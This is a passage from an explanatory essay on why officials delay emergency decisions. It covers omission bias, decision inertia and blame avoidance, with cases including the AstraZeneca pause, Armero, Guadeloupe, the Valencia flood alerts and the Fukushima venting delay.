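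Pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine was also dangerous. A third wave of infections was rising across Europe, as the New York Times reported in *A pause on AstraZeneca’s vaccine comes as Europe confronts a third wave*. Walt, Meyer and Warner (2021) reported in *‘A bitter failure’* that just 11% of people in Italy, Germany and France had been vaccinated after nearly three months. If there were 40 clots, and the vaccine caused all of them and all were fatal, it would have killed one in every 425,000 people vaccinated. If a pause made 425,000 people wait and two of them died of COVID-19 as a result, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

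That comparison uses an average, and doctors may have missed some clots. Most of the cases were in women under 55, who were also less likely than older people to die of COVID-19. A pause might have been sensible for them but was probably a mistake for people in their seventies. Governments could have stopped giving the vaccine to younger people and continued with everyone else. A few countries that never paused restricted it by age.

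There was also good reason to pause briefly, because the agency's review was due within days and would provide useful information. But restarting the campaign took longer than stopping it. The Local's *How badly did the AstraZeneca suspension hit Germany's vaccine rollout?* (2021) reported on 25 March, a week after the agency's verdict, that some German states had still not reopened online booking.

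Some governments were also influenced by what others decided. The New York Times, in *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*, described how Germany's decision put pressure on other governments, which feared that the public would punish them for seeming less careful than their neighbours. Only days earlier, Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, had told Italians that there was no clear evidence against the vaccine. Once several neighbours had stopped using it, Italy would have had to defend continuing. These pressures make it impossible to say how much of the pause was due to omission bias.

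Officials also said they were protecting public trust. YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy* found that confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine fell sharply after the suspensions, though the reports of clots might have reduced it anyway. Vaccination as a whole seems to have suffered little. A study described in a PLOS blog compared countries that paused with countries that didn't, and found a drop of less than 1% in the following weeks, small enough to be chance. People may have lost faith in AstraZeneca's vaccine but accepted another brand.

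The default is different for a service that people already use. Suppose a hospital's technicians see signs that an intruder may be inside its computer system. Switching the system off would cancel today's operations, and the patients would know whose decision had harmed them. Leaving it on might let the intruder do much more damage, but people would blame the intruder. Stopping feels like the intervention here, so the same reluctance to cause harm that helped to halt a vaccine would lead the hospital to keep the system running. Similarly, a company might find it easier to postpone releasing an AI system than to switch off one that customers already depend on, even if the evidence of danger were identical.

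### Deliberating with nothing new to learn

Omission bias makes one option look better than it is, whereas in decision inertia every option looks bad and the decision-maker keeps going back over them. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) describes people "looping" between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them when no further useful information is available. This can continue until it is too late to act.

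They distinguish inertia from avoidance, in which people turn away from a hard choice. People experiencing inertia know that delay is dangerous and are trying to decide. To an observer, both can look like ordinary patience. The table gives four reasons why the night engineer at the hypothetical dam might still not have called for an evacuation after an hour.

| Reason for the delay | What the engineer is doing | What would probably end it |
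|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | Waiting for a technician who is checking the gauge | The result of the check |
| Omission bias | Holding back because moving hospital patients could kill some of them | Stronger evidence of a breach, or a count of the likely deaths on both sides |
| Avoidance | Doing other work and leaving the question to the day shift | Someone else taking over or insisting on an answer |
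| Decision inertia | Going over the same readings and options again | A reason to commit, such as a deadline |

Decision-makers are most tempted to delay when the options are evenly matched, but that is when deliberation helps least. Suppose that evacuating costs 10, a breach would cause an avoidable loss of 100, and the chance of a breach is 10%. Evacuating now and never evacuating both cost 10 on average, so an engineer could reasonably choose either. If the engineer instead deliberates for hours, learns nothing, and then evacuates too late to prevent more than 20% of the loss, the average cost is 18 (10 for evacuating plus a 10% chance of losing 80), which is worse than either original option.

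### A plane crash without a plane

Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) studied inertia directly in *Decision inertia* by observing a two-day exercise simulating a large aeroplane crash over a city. The exercise involved 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, the fire and ambulance services and the military. Each agency worked in its own room and received realistic information for its role. The researchers recorded how often people communicated, with whom and about what, and five experts analysed the turning points afterwards.

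In *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, written for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2015) describes an exercise centred on six issues that required agencies to work together. When an issue involved more than two agencies, they were more likely to act successfully if they felt short of time. Without that pressure, people kept gathering information from colleagues in their own agency and talked less to the others. They did the same when the agencies had no shared overall goal.

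A clear goal could make up for a missing deadline. The emergency services eventually had to hand over control of the disaster to the local authority. Nobody had set a time for the handover, but the strategy unit had made it an explicit aim. The agencies spent less time in internal discussion and more time talking to each other, and they were already planning the handover during the first response to the crash.

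These findings suggest that inertia depends partly on how the task is set, not only on the decision-maker's character. But six issues in one exercise are too few to establish how much a deadline helps. The researchers didn't assign deadlines at random, so the urgent issues may also have been the simpler ones. Fradera attributes the delays to fear of regret, but the researchers drew their conclusions from communications, which are poor evidence of what participants felt. The participants also knew that nobody had died and that no inquiry would follow.

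### What commanders remember

To learn how decisions feel when the consequences are real, Power and Alison interviewed 31 emergency commanders in north-west England for *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*. Twelve were from the police, 15 from the fire service and 4 from the ambulance service, and all had at least 15 years' experience. Each chose a difficult past decision that had serious consequences and would have been hard to reverse. The incidents included riots, gas leaks, collapsed buildings and hostage-taking. The interviewers established the order of events, asked what the commander had been thinking at each point, and then asked what might have gone differently, for instance if a novice had been in charge. The interviews lasted 99 minutes on average.

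The commanders said that trying to save lives often conflicted with trying not to make things worse. Sending a crew into a damaged building might save the people inside or kill the crew. Many of their fears were about what would happen long after the incident, such as legal proceedings, embarrassment in front of colleagues and damage to their service's reputation. One police commander said that people sometimes delay decisions because they are "clouded by some of the consequences, which are not really about public safety".

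Unlike people with a simple omission bias, the commanders feared the consequences of both acting and not acting. Power and Alison suggest that the commanders' duty to take charge may even create the opposite tendency, a commission bias. That would fit the findings about defaults, since a fire commander at a burning building would have to explain a decision not to act. The commanders still described going back and forth over when to act, because acting too soon or too late could be a mistake.

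Commanders also said that having little time made decisions harder, whereas in the exercise a lack of urgency slowed people down. Both may be true. Power and Alison cite research in which time pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it. A deadline may help a committee with hours to deliberate but not a commander who already has only minutes.

The interviews can't show how common inertia is or how many minutes it wastes. The researchers did not count how many commanders mentioned each problem, because the questions varied between interviews. The commanders had volunteered, were recalling events whose outcome they knew, and may have been better than most at deciding. Several said that their experience and sense of responsibility had helped them commit to a decision, and one said that there had never been an incident with enough information.

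Ministers and executives can avoid a decision much more easily than fire commanders can. A fire commander is at the scene or in direct contact with it, has clear authority and will soon see the result of waiting. A minister may be far removed from the danger and can send the question to another committee, ask for more modelling or wait for an ally to move first. Such avoidance can look exactly like careful deliberation. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what information each meeting was expected to provide and whether it could have changed the decision.

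## Blame for acting too early and too late

The emergency commanders Power and Alison interviewed worried about legal proceedings and their service's reputation as well as about lives. Elected officials also risk losing votes. Blame avoidance means choosing, postponing or passing on a decision to limit one's exposure to criticism, lost votes or legal liability. An official can do this even after judging the danger correctly, and without the moral reluctance behind omission bias. Blame avoidance can hasten action as well as delay it, because an official who expects to be punished for acting late may order an evacuation on very weak evidence.

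### Why politicians fear blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias that makes them more sensitive to losses than to gains. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) adds that people also pay more attention to negative information, so attacks on a politician tend to work. A politician who benefits 1,000 voters and harms another 1,000 equally can therefore expect to become less popular.

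Emergency orders divide gains and losses in much the same way. A shopkeeper who closes for three days knows exactly what the order cost, but the people it saved may never learn they were in danger.

Weaver wrote that politicians can avoid blame by keeping an issue off the agenda, passing it to someone else, finding a scapegoat, or joining the popular side once it is clear. In an emergency, a minister might keep a warning off the cabinet's agenda, refer it to a technical committee, or wait until neighbouring governments have acted, as several governments did before suspending AstraZeneca's vaccine.

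The theory can seem to explain anything, since a prompt evacuation can be attributed to the mayor's fear of looking negligent and a slow one to the fear of looking hysterical. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, warns that analysts often invoke blame as a motive without understanding it well. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish what officials do to avoid blame before any arises from what they do afterwards. This distinction is useful for disasters because a minister who accuses a subordinate after a flood may not have been thinking about blame while the water was rising.

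### The official's private calculation

In the earlier examples, acting cost 10 and prevented a loss of 100, so the cost-loss rule put the action threshold at 10%. A false alarm wastes 10, and a miss costs 90 more than acting would have. Officials who think only about themselves make the same comparison using blame. If F is the blame for a false alarm and M is the blame for a miss, they will act when the probability of harm is above

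F / (F + M).

This private threshold equals the public one only if a miss brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm. The invented figures below show how the private threshold can be higher or lower than the public one.

| The official's situation | Blame for a false alarm | Blame for a miss | Private threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame matches the public's losses | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Voters are still angry about the last false alarm | 3 | 9 | 25% |
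| If disaster strikes, people will mostly blame the forecasters | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| A court is investigating the official's predecessor for acting late | 1 | 49 | 2% |

Suppose a warning implies a 20% chance of disaster. Evacuating would cause the public a loss of 10, compared with an average loss of 20 from staying, yet the officials in the second and third rows will wait. If the chance is only 5%, the average loss from staying falls to 5, which is less than the loss from evacuating, and only the official in the last row will order an evacuation.

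Officials can also reduce both kinds of blame at once by referring the question to a committee. If this cuts F and M by two thirds, the private threshold stays the same, but the official is better off whatever the probability. The town is worse off because it loses the hours the committee takes. Blame avoidance may therefore lead officials to postpone action more often than to refuse it outright.

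### Decisions that people have to justify

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) tested this in an experiment. Participants judged whether a drug that would help many patients but harm some should be on the market. Some were told the drug was already on sale, and others were told it was not. Some also expected to have to justify their decision.

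People accepted more risk from a drug already on sale than from a new one. Having to justify the decision widened this gap when a change would create victims. Participants who had to justify a decision about a new drug were also especially inclined to postpone it or pass it to someone else, even though patients would go without the drug in the meantime.

Ordering an evacuation is like approving the new drug, because both change the status quo and may hurt people who would otherwise have been safe. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accountability can cause delay. But the participants were playing a role, and a drug regulator has months to decide, so the experiment can't show how long accountability would delay a mayor when a river is rising.

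Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Accountability helps most when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess, and who will judge how they decided instead of how things turned out. Usually, though, officials in an emergency can guess what the public will say if they fail to act and disaster follows, and the public will judge them mainly by the outcome.

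*Trade-offs in a Tempest* (Dye, Eggers and Shapira, 2014) examines local officials' evacuation decisions before hurricanes. These officials answer to groups that want different things and often control resources the officials need. Hotel owners, for example, may fear an unnecessary evacuation, while residents of low-lying streets may fear a late one. According to a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where two of the three researchers worked, the threshold for acting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

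This fits the private calculation, but a conscientious official could act the same way. A hotel's lost bookings are a cost of evacuating and belong in C, and residents' lives belong in L. Officials who respond to these groups distort the decision only if they give one group's losses more weight than they deserve, for instance because that group is better organised. Researchers can hardly distinguish the two explanations by studying when officials issued orders, because they would need an independent measure of what each evacuation was worth.

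How harshly the public judges false alarms is also uncertain. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, warns that the reaction can be "swift and severe" when officials wrongly order a mandatory evacuation. Yet NYU Stern notes that Florida's officials were widely praised for acting decisively before Hurricane Irma in 2017, even though a fifth of evacuees may have left home needlessly. Irma did strike Florida, which probably made the unnecessary evacuations easy to forgive. Officials can't count on the same reaction if they evacuate a city and the storm turns out to sea.

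### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. Politicians who wanted votes therefore had a reason to neglect preparedness, even though it was the better investment.

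Early evacuation has the same disadvantage as preparedness, since its benefits are hard to see. But voters are far more likely to notice an order to leave home than a preparedness grant. The study shows that prevention earns little credit, but it does not show whether voters punish a false alarm. Negativity bias may also affect voting less than Weaver supposed, at least in some policy areas. There is evidence, for example, that voters reward welfare expansions about as much as they punish cuts.

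In *Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín combined daily records of governments' restrictions with countries' electoral calendars. Among leaders who could run for re-election, those with an election coming sooner imposed less strict measures. Most of these election dates were fixed long before the pandemic, so it can't explain why some leaders faced voters sooner than others.

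These leaders seem to have expected more blame for restrictions than for infections. That may be because closures hurt immediately, while the deaths they prevent would come weeks later and be hard to trace to any one decision. A leader facing an election in six weeks has more reason to care about that delay than one facing an election in three years. But the finding doesn't show that the restrictions were too weak. Leaders far from an election may have been too strict, and the losses of voters who lose their jobs in a lockdown should count too.

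### The fear of crying wolf

Officials can give a more public-spirited reason for avoiding false alarms: people may ignore the next warning. If so, that harm should be counted among the public's losses from a false alarm. Suppose that one false alarm leads an extra 5% of residents to ignore the next order that turns out to be necessary, and the avoidable loss is again 100. The loss from the false alarm then rises from 10 to 15, and the threshold for acting rises from 10% to about 14%. For the threshold to double, the false alarm would have to lead an extra 12.5% of residents to ignore that order. The size of the effect therefore matters a good deal, and researchers who measured it in different ways have reached different results.

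The most worrying result comes from the tornado study described earlier, which linked a higher share of false alarms to more deaths. The study is stronger than a survey because it counts casualties instead of asking people what they would do. But forecasters may issue more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to predict, and that difficulty could itself put people there in more danger. The study controlled for many differences between tornadoes, but it cannot fully rule out this explanation because false alarms can't be randomly assigned to counties.

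If false alarms kill people by destroying trust, residents should notice them. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto tested whether they do in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), using four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's actual record. That record also didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter.

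An earlier survey, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015), also found that people misjudged the local false alarm rate. In that survey, however, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. A rate that people don't perceive seems unlikely to change their behaviour, unless they learn from their neighbours to ignore sirens. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which are weaker evidence than data on deaths.

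In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave groups of participants computer advice with different rates of false alarms. Each night in the experiment, participants used this advice and a temperature forecast to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Salting had a cost, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty.

Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether participants followed the advice, but telling them the probability of a freeze improved both their compliance and their decisions. However, participants could lose only points in a game, and none had to leave home.

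The most relevant evidence on costly evacuations may be *Crying Wolf* (1998), in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. South Carolina had evacuated people for the first, Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina. That false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second, Fran, a few weeks later, perhaps because they understood that hurricanes change course.

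The studies suggest that one false alarm does little harm to trust if it is explained, while a long run of them may do more. An official who has ordered no evacuation for years therefore has a weak case for delaying one to protect trust in future warnings. The argument is still tempting because it sounds better than admitting concern about the next election.

### Armero, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, began showing signs of unrest in late 1984. An eruption could melt part of the ice and send a lahar, a fast flow of mud and rock, down the river valleys. The town of Armero, with nearly 30,000 people, stood more than 70 kilometres from the summit, on ground that lahars had buried in 1595 and 1845.

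*The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz Volcano Catastrophe* (1990), by the volcanologist Barry Voight, is the most detailed account of the decisions. On 11 September 1985 a steam explosion sent a lahar 27 kilometres down one valley. On 7 October Colombia's geological service presented a hazard map that placed Armero in the path of lahars. Critics called the map alarmist, and businesses worried that it would hurt trade and property values. Officials made some preparations but did not evacuate the town.

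On 13 November the volcano exploded shortly after 3 p.m., and ash fell on Armero later that afternoon. People heard over the radio that they should stay calm. Regional officials discussed an evacuation that evening, but most residents never received an effective order. The main eruption began just after 9 p.m., and the lahar reached the town a little before 11:30. It killed more than 20,000 people there, many of whom could have walked to high ground in time.

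Voight attributed the disaster to "cumulative human error". He judged that the technology had worked well enough, and that the authorities had delayed evacuation until it was too late because they were unwilling to accept the economic and political damage from evacuating early or from a false alarm.

Officials in Colombia faced two decisions, and fear of a false alarm explains the one they made in October much better than the other. At that point scientists could say where a lahar would go but not when it would come. Evacuating Armero would have meant keeping nearly 30,000 people from their homes and farms for weeks or years, perhaps for nothing. The officials' reluctance to order this was understandable, whether they were worried about the town or about themselves.

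By the evening of 13 November, an evacuation needed to last only one night. Suppose that sending people uphill in the dark would have killed 20 of them and staying in town during a lahar would have killed 20,000. Counting only lives, an evacuation order was worth giving if the chance of a lahar was above one in a thousand. Blame for an unnecessary night away from home can hardly have outweighed the risk to lives. Poor communications, a storm, a power cut and the lack of a rehearsed plan probably explain more of the delay in the last few hours than fear of blame does, although that fear may have been one reason nobody had rehearsed a plan.

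### Guadeloupe, 1976

In 1976, French officials ordered the kind of evacuation that Colombian officials avoided in October 1985. La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began a series of steam explosions that July. On 15 August the authorities ordered more than 70,000 people to leave, and many stayed away for months. Magma never reached the surface, and the volcano killed nobody.

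Officials in Guadeloupe had strong reason to fear acting too late. In 1902, Mount Pelée, on the neighbouring island of Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people after the authorities failed to evacuate Saint-Pierre. Scientists disagreed publicly about whether Guadeloupe faced a similar eruption. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff said there was no danger of a major eruption, while the geochemist Claude Allègre supported the evacuation. Tazieff was right, but he still lost his post at the Paris institute that Allègre directed.

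People have often remembered the Guadeloupe evacuation as a fiasco, but Thea Hincks and colleagues (2014) concluded that the signs recorded at the time supported the decision to evacuate. Their paper, *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano*, combined those signs in a probabilistic model. The model can't remove hindsight entirely, because the researchers had to choose how much weight to give each sign. Even so, the result suggests that the order was reasonable when officials gave it and that the outcome was bad luck.

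Colombian officials had enough reasons of their own to dread a false alarm, so the delay at Armero can't simply be attributed to Guadeloupe. The two cases are more useful for comparing the disruption caused by long and short evacuations. If 70,000 people stay away for 100 days, they lose seven million days at home. Colombia could have emptied Armero for a single night more than 200 times before causing as much disruption. A false alarm that lasts for months is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive a short one would be, although officials who remember the long one may fear both.

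### The alert in Valencia

Both errors have recently drawn blame in Spain. The country's ES-Alert system sends a message with a loud alarm to every mobile phone in an area. In September 2023 the Madrid region used it to warn of dangerous rain and urge people not to travel, but less rain fell than forecast. Ara's *Why is the government increasingly using emergency alerts on mobile phones?* (2025) recounts the reaction. Juanma Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said that a public body warning of extreme danger "must be very sure" because of the social and economic consequences. Madrid's president, Isabel Díaz Ayuso, a member of the same party, replied that people should focus on what the alert had prevented.

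Thirteen months later, on 29 October 2024, a dana (an isolated mass of cold air at high altitude that can bring torrential rain) flooded towns around Valencia. The regional government sent its alert at 8:11 p.m., when many people were already trapped. About 230 people died. The mayor of Catarroja, Lorena Silvent, told the investigating judge that the message arrived while people were rescuing residents and that the emergency service had never called her (Marco, 2026, *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana*).

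Others had seen the danger sooner. Ara reports that technicians at the emergency coordination centre had wanted the alert out before 7 p.m. A central government official testified that during a break in the centre's meeting, she received a call from Madrid asking why nobody was sending it (Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA*). An hour and a half before the regional alert, the mayor of Carlet, Laura Sáez, told residents to go to upper floors (Marco's *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*, 2026).

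The public evidence doesn't establish that regional officials held back because they feared another Madrid. Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for emergencies, admitted that she had not known the alert system existed until that day. If that is true, part of the delay came from ignorance of the system rather than fear of being blamed for using it.

Blame avoidance is much easier to see after the flood. Carlos Mazón, then the region's president, resigned about a year later. According to Barrionuevo (2026), in *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA*, he told the judge in September 2026 that he had had no direct responsibility for the emergency, denied holding back the alert and pointed to Pradas, his former minister. This is what Weaver called passing the buck, but it happened almost two years after the alert, so it does not explain the alert's timing.

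### The court case

The judge is investigating Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who was a senior emergencies official under Pradas. Only a higher court can investigate Mazón, because he is still a member of the regional parliament. The regional high court refused to investigate his handling of the flood (El Plural, 2026, *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio*). Prosecutors have since been considering whether he gave false testimony to a committee of the national parliament. In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the regional court's ruling before deciding whether to take up a complaint about that testimony (Pellicer Terol, 2026, *El Supremo recaba el auto del TSJCV sobre Mazón*).

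The judge has also extended her investigation by six months from the end of October 2026 because of its complexity (Crónica Central, 2026, *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses la instrucción*). In a ruling that month, she found clear indications that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia. She thought an alert telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives there (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*).

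*La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the judge investigating the dana floods was examining a failed meeting the regional government had called to warn of the risk at the Forata dam. She also ruled out speculative investigations of the mayors of flooded towns, because they had no legal duty to protect people in that emergency. The case was still at the investigation stage.

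These rulings greatly increase the blame that anyone in Pradas's old post can expect for a miss, but they leave a mayor's incentives mostly unchanged. They also raise the problem of hindsight, because the judge has to decide what officials should have understood during a confusing afternoon when she already knows how many people died. The technicians' request and the Carlet warning are useful evidence because they show what people concluded before the outcome was known.

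### Better timing or more alarms

Officials in Spain have become more willing to send alerts. *Un país en alerta* (Caballero and Galán, 2026) reports that the number of alerts has risen tenfold since the 2024 flood and counts 47 between 1 and 19 October 2026, all for rain. The Valencian government sent one at 3:28 p.m. on 28 September 2025, shortly after the weather agency declared a red alert and before a storm arrived. The judge in the flood case asked for a report on that alert, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). A prompt alert may therefore become evidence against a predecessor who acted late.

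Fear of prosecution can't explain the whole increase. The first alert went out only in February 2023, so officials were still learning to use the system when Valencia flooded. In Catalonia, Ara counts 85 alerts up to 19 August 2025, excluding drills. Wildfires prompted 57 of them, floods 20 and chemical emergencies 8. July 2025, a month of large fires, accounts for more than half of the messages sent that year up to then. Catalonia sent 75 in all of 2025, nearly double the previous year's total, according to Diari Catalunya's *Civil Protection activates ES-Alert five times in January* (2026).

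Some evidence also points to better timing. When a storm named Adam reached Valencia in October 2026, the regional government sent six alerts and held four meetings of its coordination centre, starting two days before the floods (El Plural's *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras*, 2026). At least four people died, although the town of Pego received 620 litres of rain per square metre, according to Qué!'s *La DANA Adam deja cuatro víctimas en Valencia y lluvias históricas* (2026). The 2024 floods killed about 230 people, but the alerts may not explain the difference, because the two storms dropped their rain on different places and people who remember 2024 may stay off the roads even without an alert.

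A month earlier, in mid-September 2026, the threat of blame had not prevented a late warning. An alert reached phones in Valencia at 10:08 p.m., after water had entered streets and ground floors and the airport had closed. Victims' groups protested at the delay (Cerrada, 2026, *Las víctimas de la DANA estallan por la "tardanza" del ES-Alert*). Prosecuting officials for a late decision can't speed up a later one if those making it don't know how fast the water is rising.

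Whether a lower threshold helps depends on what the official is ordering. Suppose telling people to go upstairs costs 0.5 and prevents a loss of 50. The public threshold is then 1%, so an official who acts at 2% for fear of the courts is still slightly too slow. If the same official applies the 2% threshold to a full evacuation, for which the public threshold is 10%, most of the extra orders will do more harm than good. Punishing lateness is therefore more likely to improve the timing of low-cost warnings than of costly orders.

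Even warnings that cause little disruption may lose their effect if people receive too many. Paüls, a Catalan village of just over 500 people, received eight in less than nine months of 2025, though serious fires and heavy rain affected the area. Victims' associations in Valencia have asked for alerts that match the severity of the threat, so that people are neither warned late, as in 2024, nor sent a message every time it rains (Libertad Digital's *Víctimas de la DANA exigen medir las alertas para evitar la desconfianza*, 2026). Their concern about excess deserves attention because they have strong reason to want early warnings. Judging whether alerts are too frequent or too late would require knowing how long before the danger each one arrived and how many were followed by no danger, as well as the total.

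An alert's wording matters as much as its timing. The mayor of Carlet had told people to go to upper floors, but the regional alert in 2024 did not. Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*, reports that in November 2026 the judge said staying indoors had been the wrong advice for people in ground-floor homes and garages. An official who worries only about being blamed for acting late can avoid that blame by sending an early message that fails to tell people to leave their basements.

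## From order to execution in the Fukushima venting delay

In Valencia, a working system could deliver the alert as soon as somebody approved it, but staff at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan still had most of the work to do after getting approval. Just after midnight on 12 March 2011, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, told his staff to prepare to release steam from the Unit 1 reactor. The government agreed within an hour and a half, but the pressure did not fall until 2:30 that afternoon.

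Of the five stages of delay, authorisation and execution took far longer that night than the decision did, although critics have blamed the delay on reluctance to release radioactive steam. The surviving records show how most of the hours were spent.

### What venting does

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, the water around the fuel boils, and steam and other gases collect in the containment, a sealed shell around the reactor. If the pressure gets too high, the shell can break and let radioactive material escape uncontrolled. Venting lowers the pressure by letting some of the gas out through a chimney. If the fuel is already damaged, the gas carries radioactive material, so the operator accepts a definite release to avoid a possible one that would be much worse.

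The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, explains that staff prefer to vent gas that has passed through a pool of water in the containment, because the water traps radioactive material. At Unit 1 the gas then had to pass through two valves, one driven by a motor and one by compressed air, and a disk that bursts at a set pressure. Without electricity, someone had to open both valves by hand or find another way to power them.

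Venting probably could not have saved the fuel, because the chance to protect it had passed before anyone asked to vent. TEPCO later concluded that Unit 1 lost almost all its cooling when the tsunami struck and that core damage soon followed. Venting could still limit how much radioactive material escaped, and lower pressure would have made it easier to pump water in.

### Unit 1 hour by hour

The table combines the International Atomic Energy Agency's chronology, *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*, with TEPCO's *Measures Taken at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station and Fukushima Daini* (2011). The last column gives the cause that best explains each interval, though several causes overlapped.

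| Interval | Length | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:37 p.m. to 11:50 p.m., 11 March | 8 h 13 min | The tsunami cuts the power, and nobody can read the containment pressure until staff connect a small generator to the gauge | Physical obstacles |
| 11:50 p.m. to 12:06 a.m. | 16 min | The gauge shows about 6 bar, above the limit of 5.3, and Yoshida orders preparations | Judgement |
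| 12:06 to 1:30 a.m. | 1 h 24 min | TEPCO's president agrees, then the prime minister, the industry minister and the nuclear regulator | Approval |
| 1:30 to 3:06 a.m. | 1 h 36 min | Headquarters tells the plant to wait until the minister has announced the venting | Approval |
| 3:06 to 6:50 a.m. | 3 h 44 min | Staff gather equipment while radiation rises, and the minister issues a formal order | Physical obstacles |
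| 6:50 to 8:03 a.m. | 1 h 13 min | The prime minister visits from 7:11, and Yoshida sets the start for 9:00 | Unclear |
| 8:03 to 9:04 a.m. | 1 h 1 min | TEPCO waits for news that people have left the nearby town of Okuma, which comes at 9:02 | Evacuation |
| 9:04 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. | 5 h 26 min | Staff struggle with the valves until the pressure falls | Physical obstacles |
| 2:30 to 3:36 p.m. | 1 h 6 min | The venting works, but hydrogen explodes in the reactor building | None |

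Pressure fell 14 hours and 24 minutes after Yoshida's order. Approval and the announcement took three hours of that time, and physical obstacles took about nine.

The six operators assigned to open the vent valves formed three pairs, because one person could do little alone in complete darkness. They had no way to communicate from inside the building, so each pair had to return before the next could leave. Some young operators volunteered, but the shift supervisor and his deputies took the places on the teams. Staff had calculated that a person could spend 17 minutes near the second valve without exceeding the emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts.

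The first pair opened the motor-driven valve a quarter of the way, as the procedure required, and each received about 25 millisieverts. The second pair turned back before reaching the air-driven valve, and one of them had already received 106 millisieverts. Operators in the control room then cancelled the third trip and tried three times to open the valve remotely with whatever air was left in the pipes, but they could not tell whether it had moved. Staff eventually found an air compressor in a contractor's office on the site, searched for an adaptor to fit it, and started it at about 2 p.m.

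### Testing the charge of reluctance

TEPCO acknowledges the accusation that it delayed venting because it did not want to release radioactive material. The accusation is plausible because a company that vents causes the release itself, whereas people might blame the tsunami if the containment burst. Omission bias and fear of blame would therefore both favour waiting. Yoshida also sought approval from Tokyo, and his staff waited for a press conference.

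The timing suggests that waiting for approval was not the main cause of the delay. Yoshida's staff had begun studying the procedure and locating the valves the previous evening, and he gave his order 16 minutes after the first pressure reading. By 3:06 a.m. the government had agreed and told the public, but no one went to the valves for six more hours.

Danger and lack of preparation caused most of the delay in those hours. At 3:45 a.m. staff opened the door of the reactor building to measure radiation, saw white vapour and shut it again. Radiation at the plant's main gate rose more than eightfold between 4:00 and 4:23. At about 4:30 the plant's emergency centre barred control room staff from working outside, because an aftershock might bring another tsunami. The industry minister formally ordered the venting at 6:50, more than five hours after TEPCO had asked to do it, but the order did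 not make the valves easier to reach.

By then, refusing to vent would not have kept the radioactive material in. Pressure in the containment had reached 8.4 bar at 2:30 a.m., about 60% above its limit. At 4:19 staff noted that the pressure had dropped without any venting, and at 5:14 TEPCO told the government that radioactive material was leaking out.

The three hours of approvals may still have done more harm than their length suggests. Radiation was rising, so two workers who went in at 1:30 a.m. might have reached the second valve. Nobody can confirm this because nobody measured the radiation near the valve at that time, and radiation had already made the building too dangerous for normal entry before midnight.

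The compressor is a better example of avoidable delay. Staff began arranging for one only after the second pair turned back at about 9:30, and took another five hours to open the valve. Looking for a compressor required no permission from Tokyo and no evacuation. If someone had started when Yoshida gave his order, the valve might have opened at about 5 a.m., although darkness and debris would probably have slowed the search. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the staff were dealing with six reactors and expected to open the smaller air-driven valve by hand because their drawings showed a handle on it. But they knew by midnight how dangerous the building had become, which was a good reason to work on a second method at the same time.

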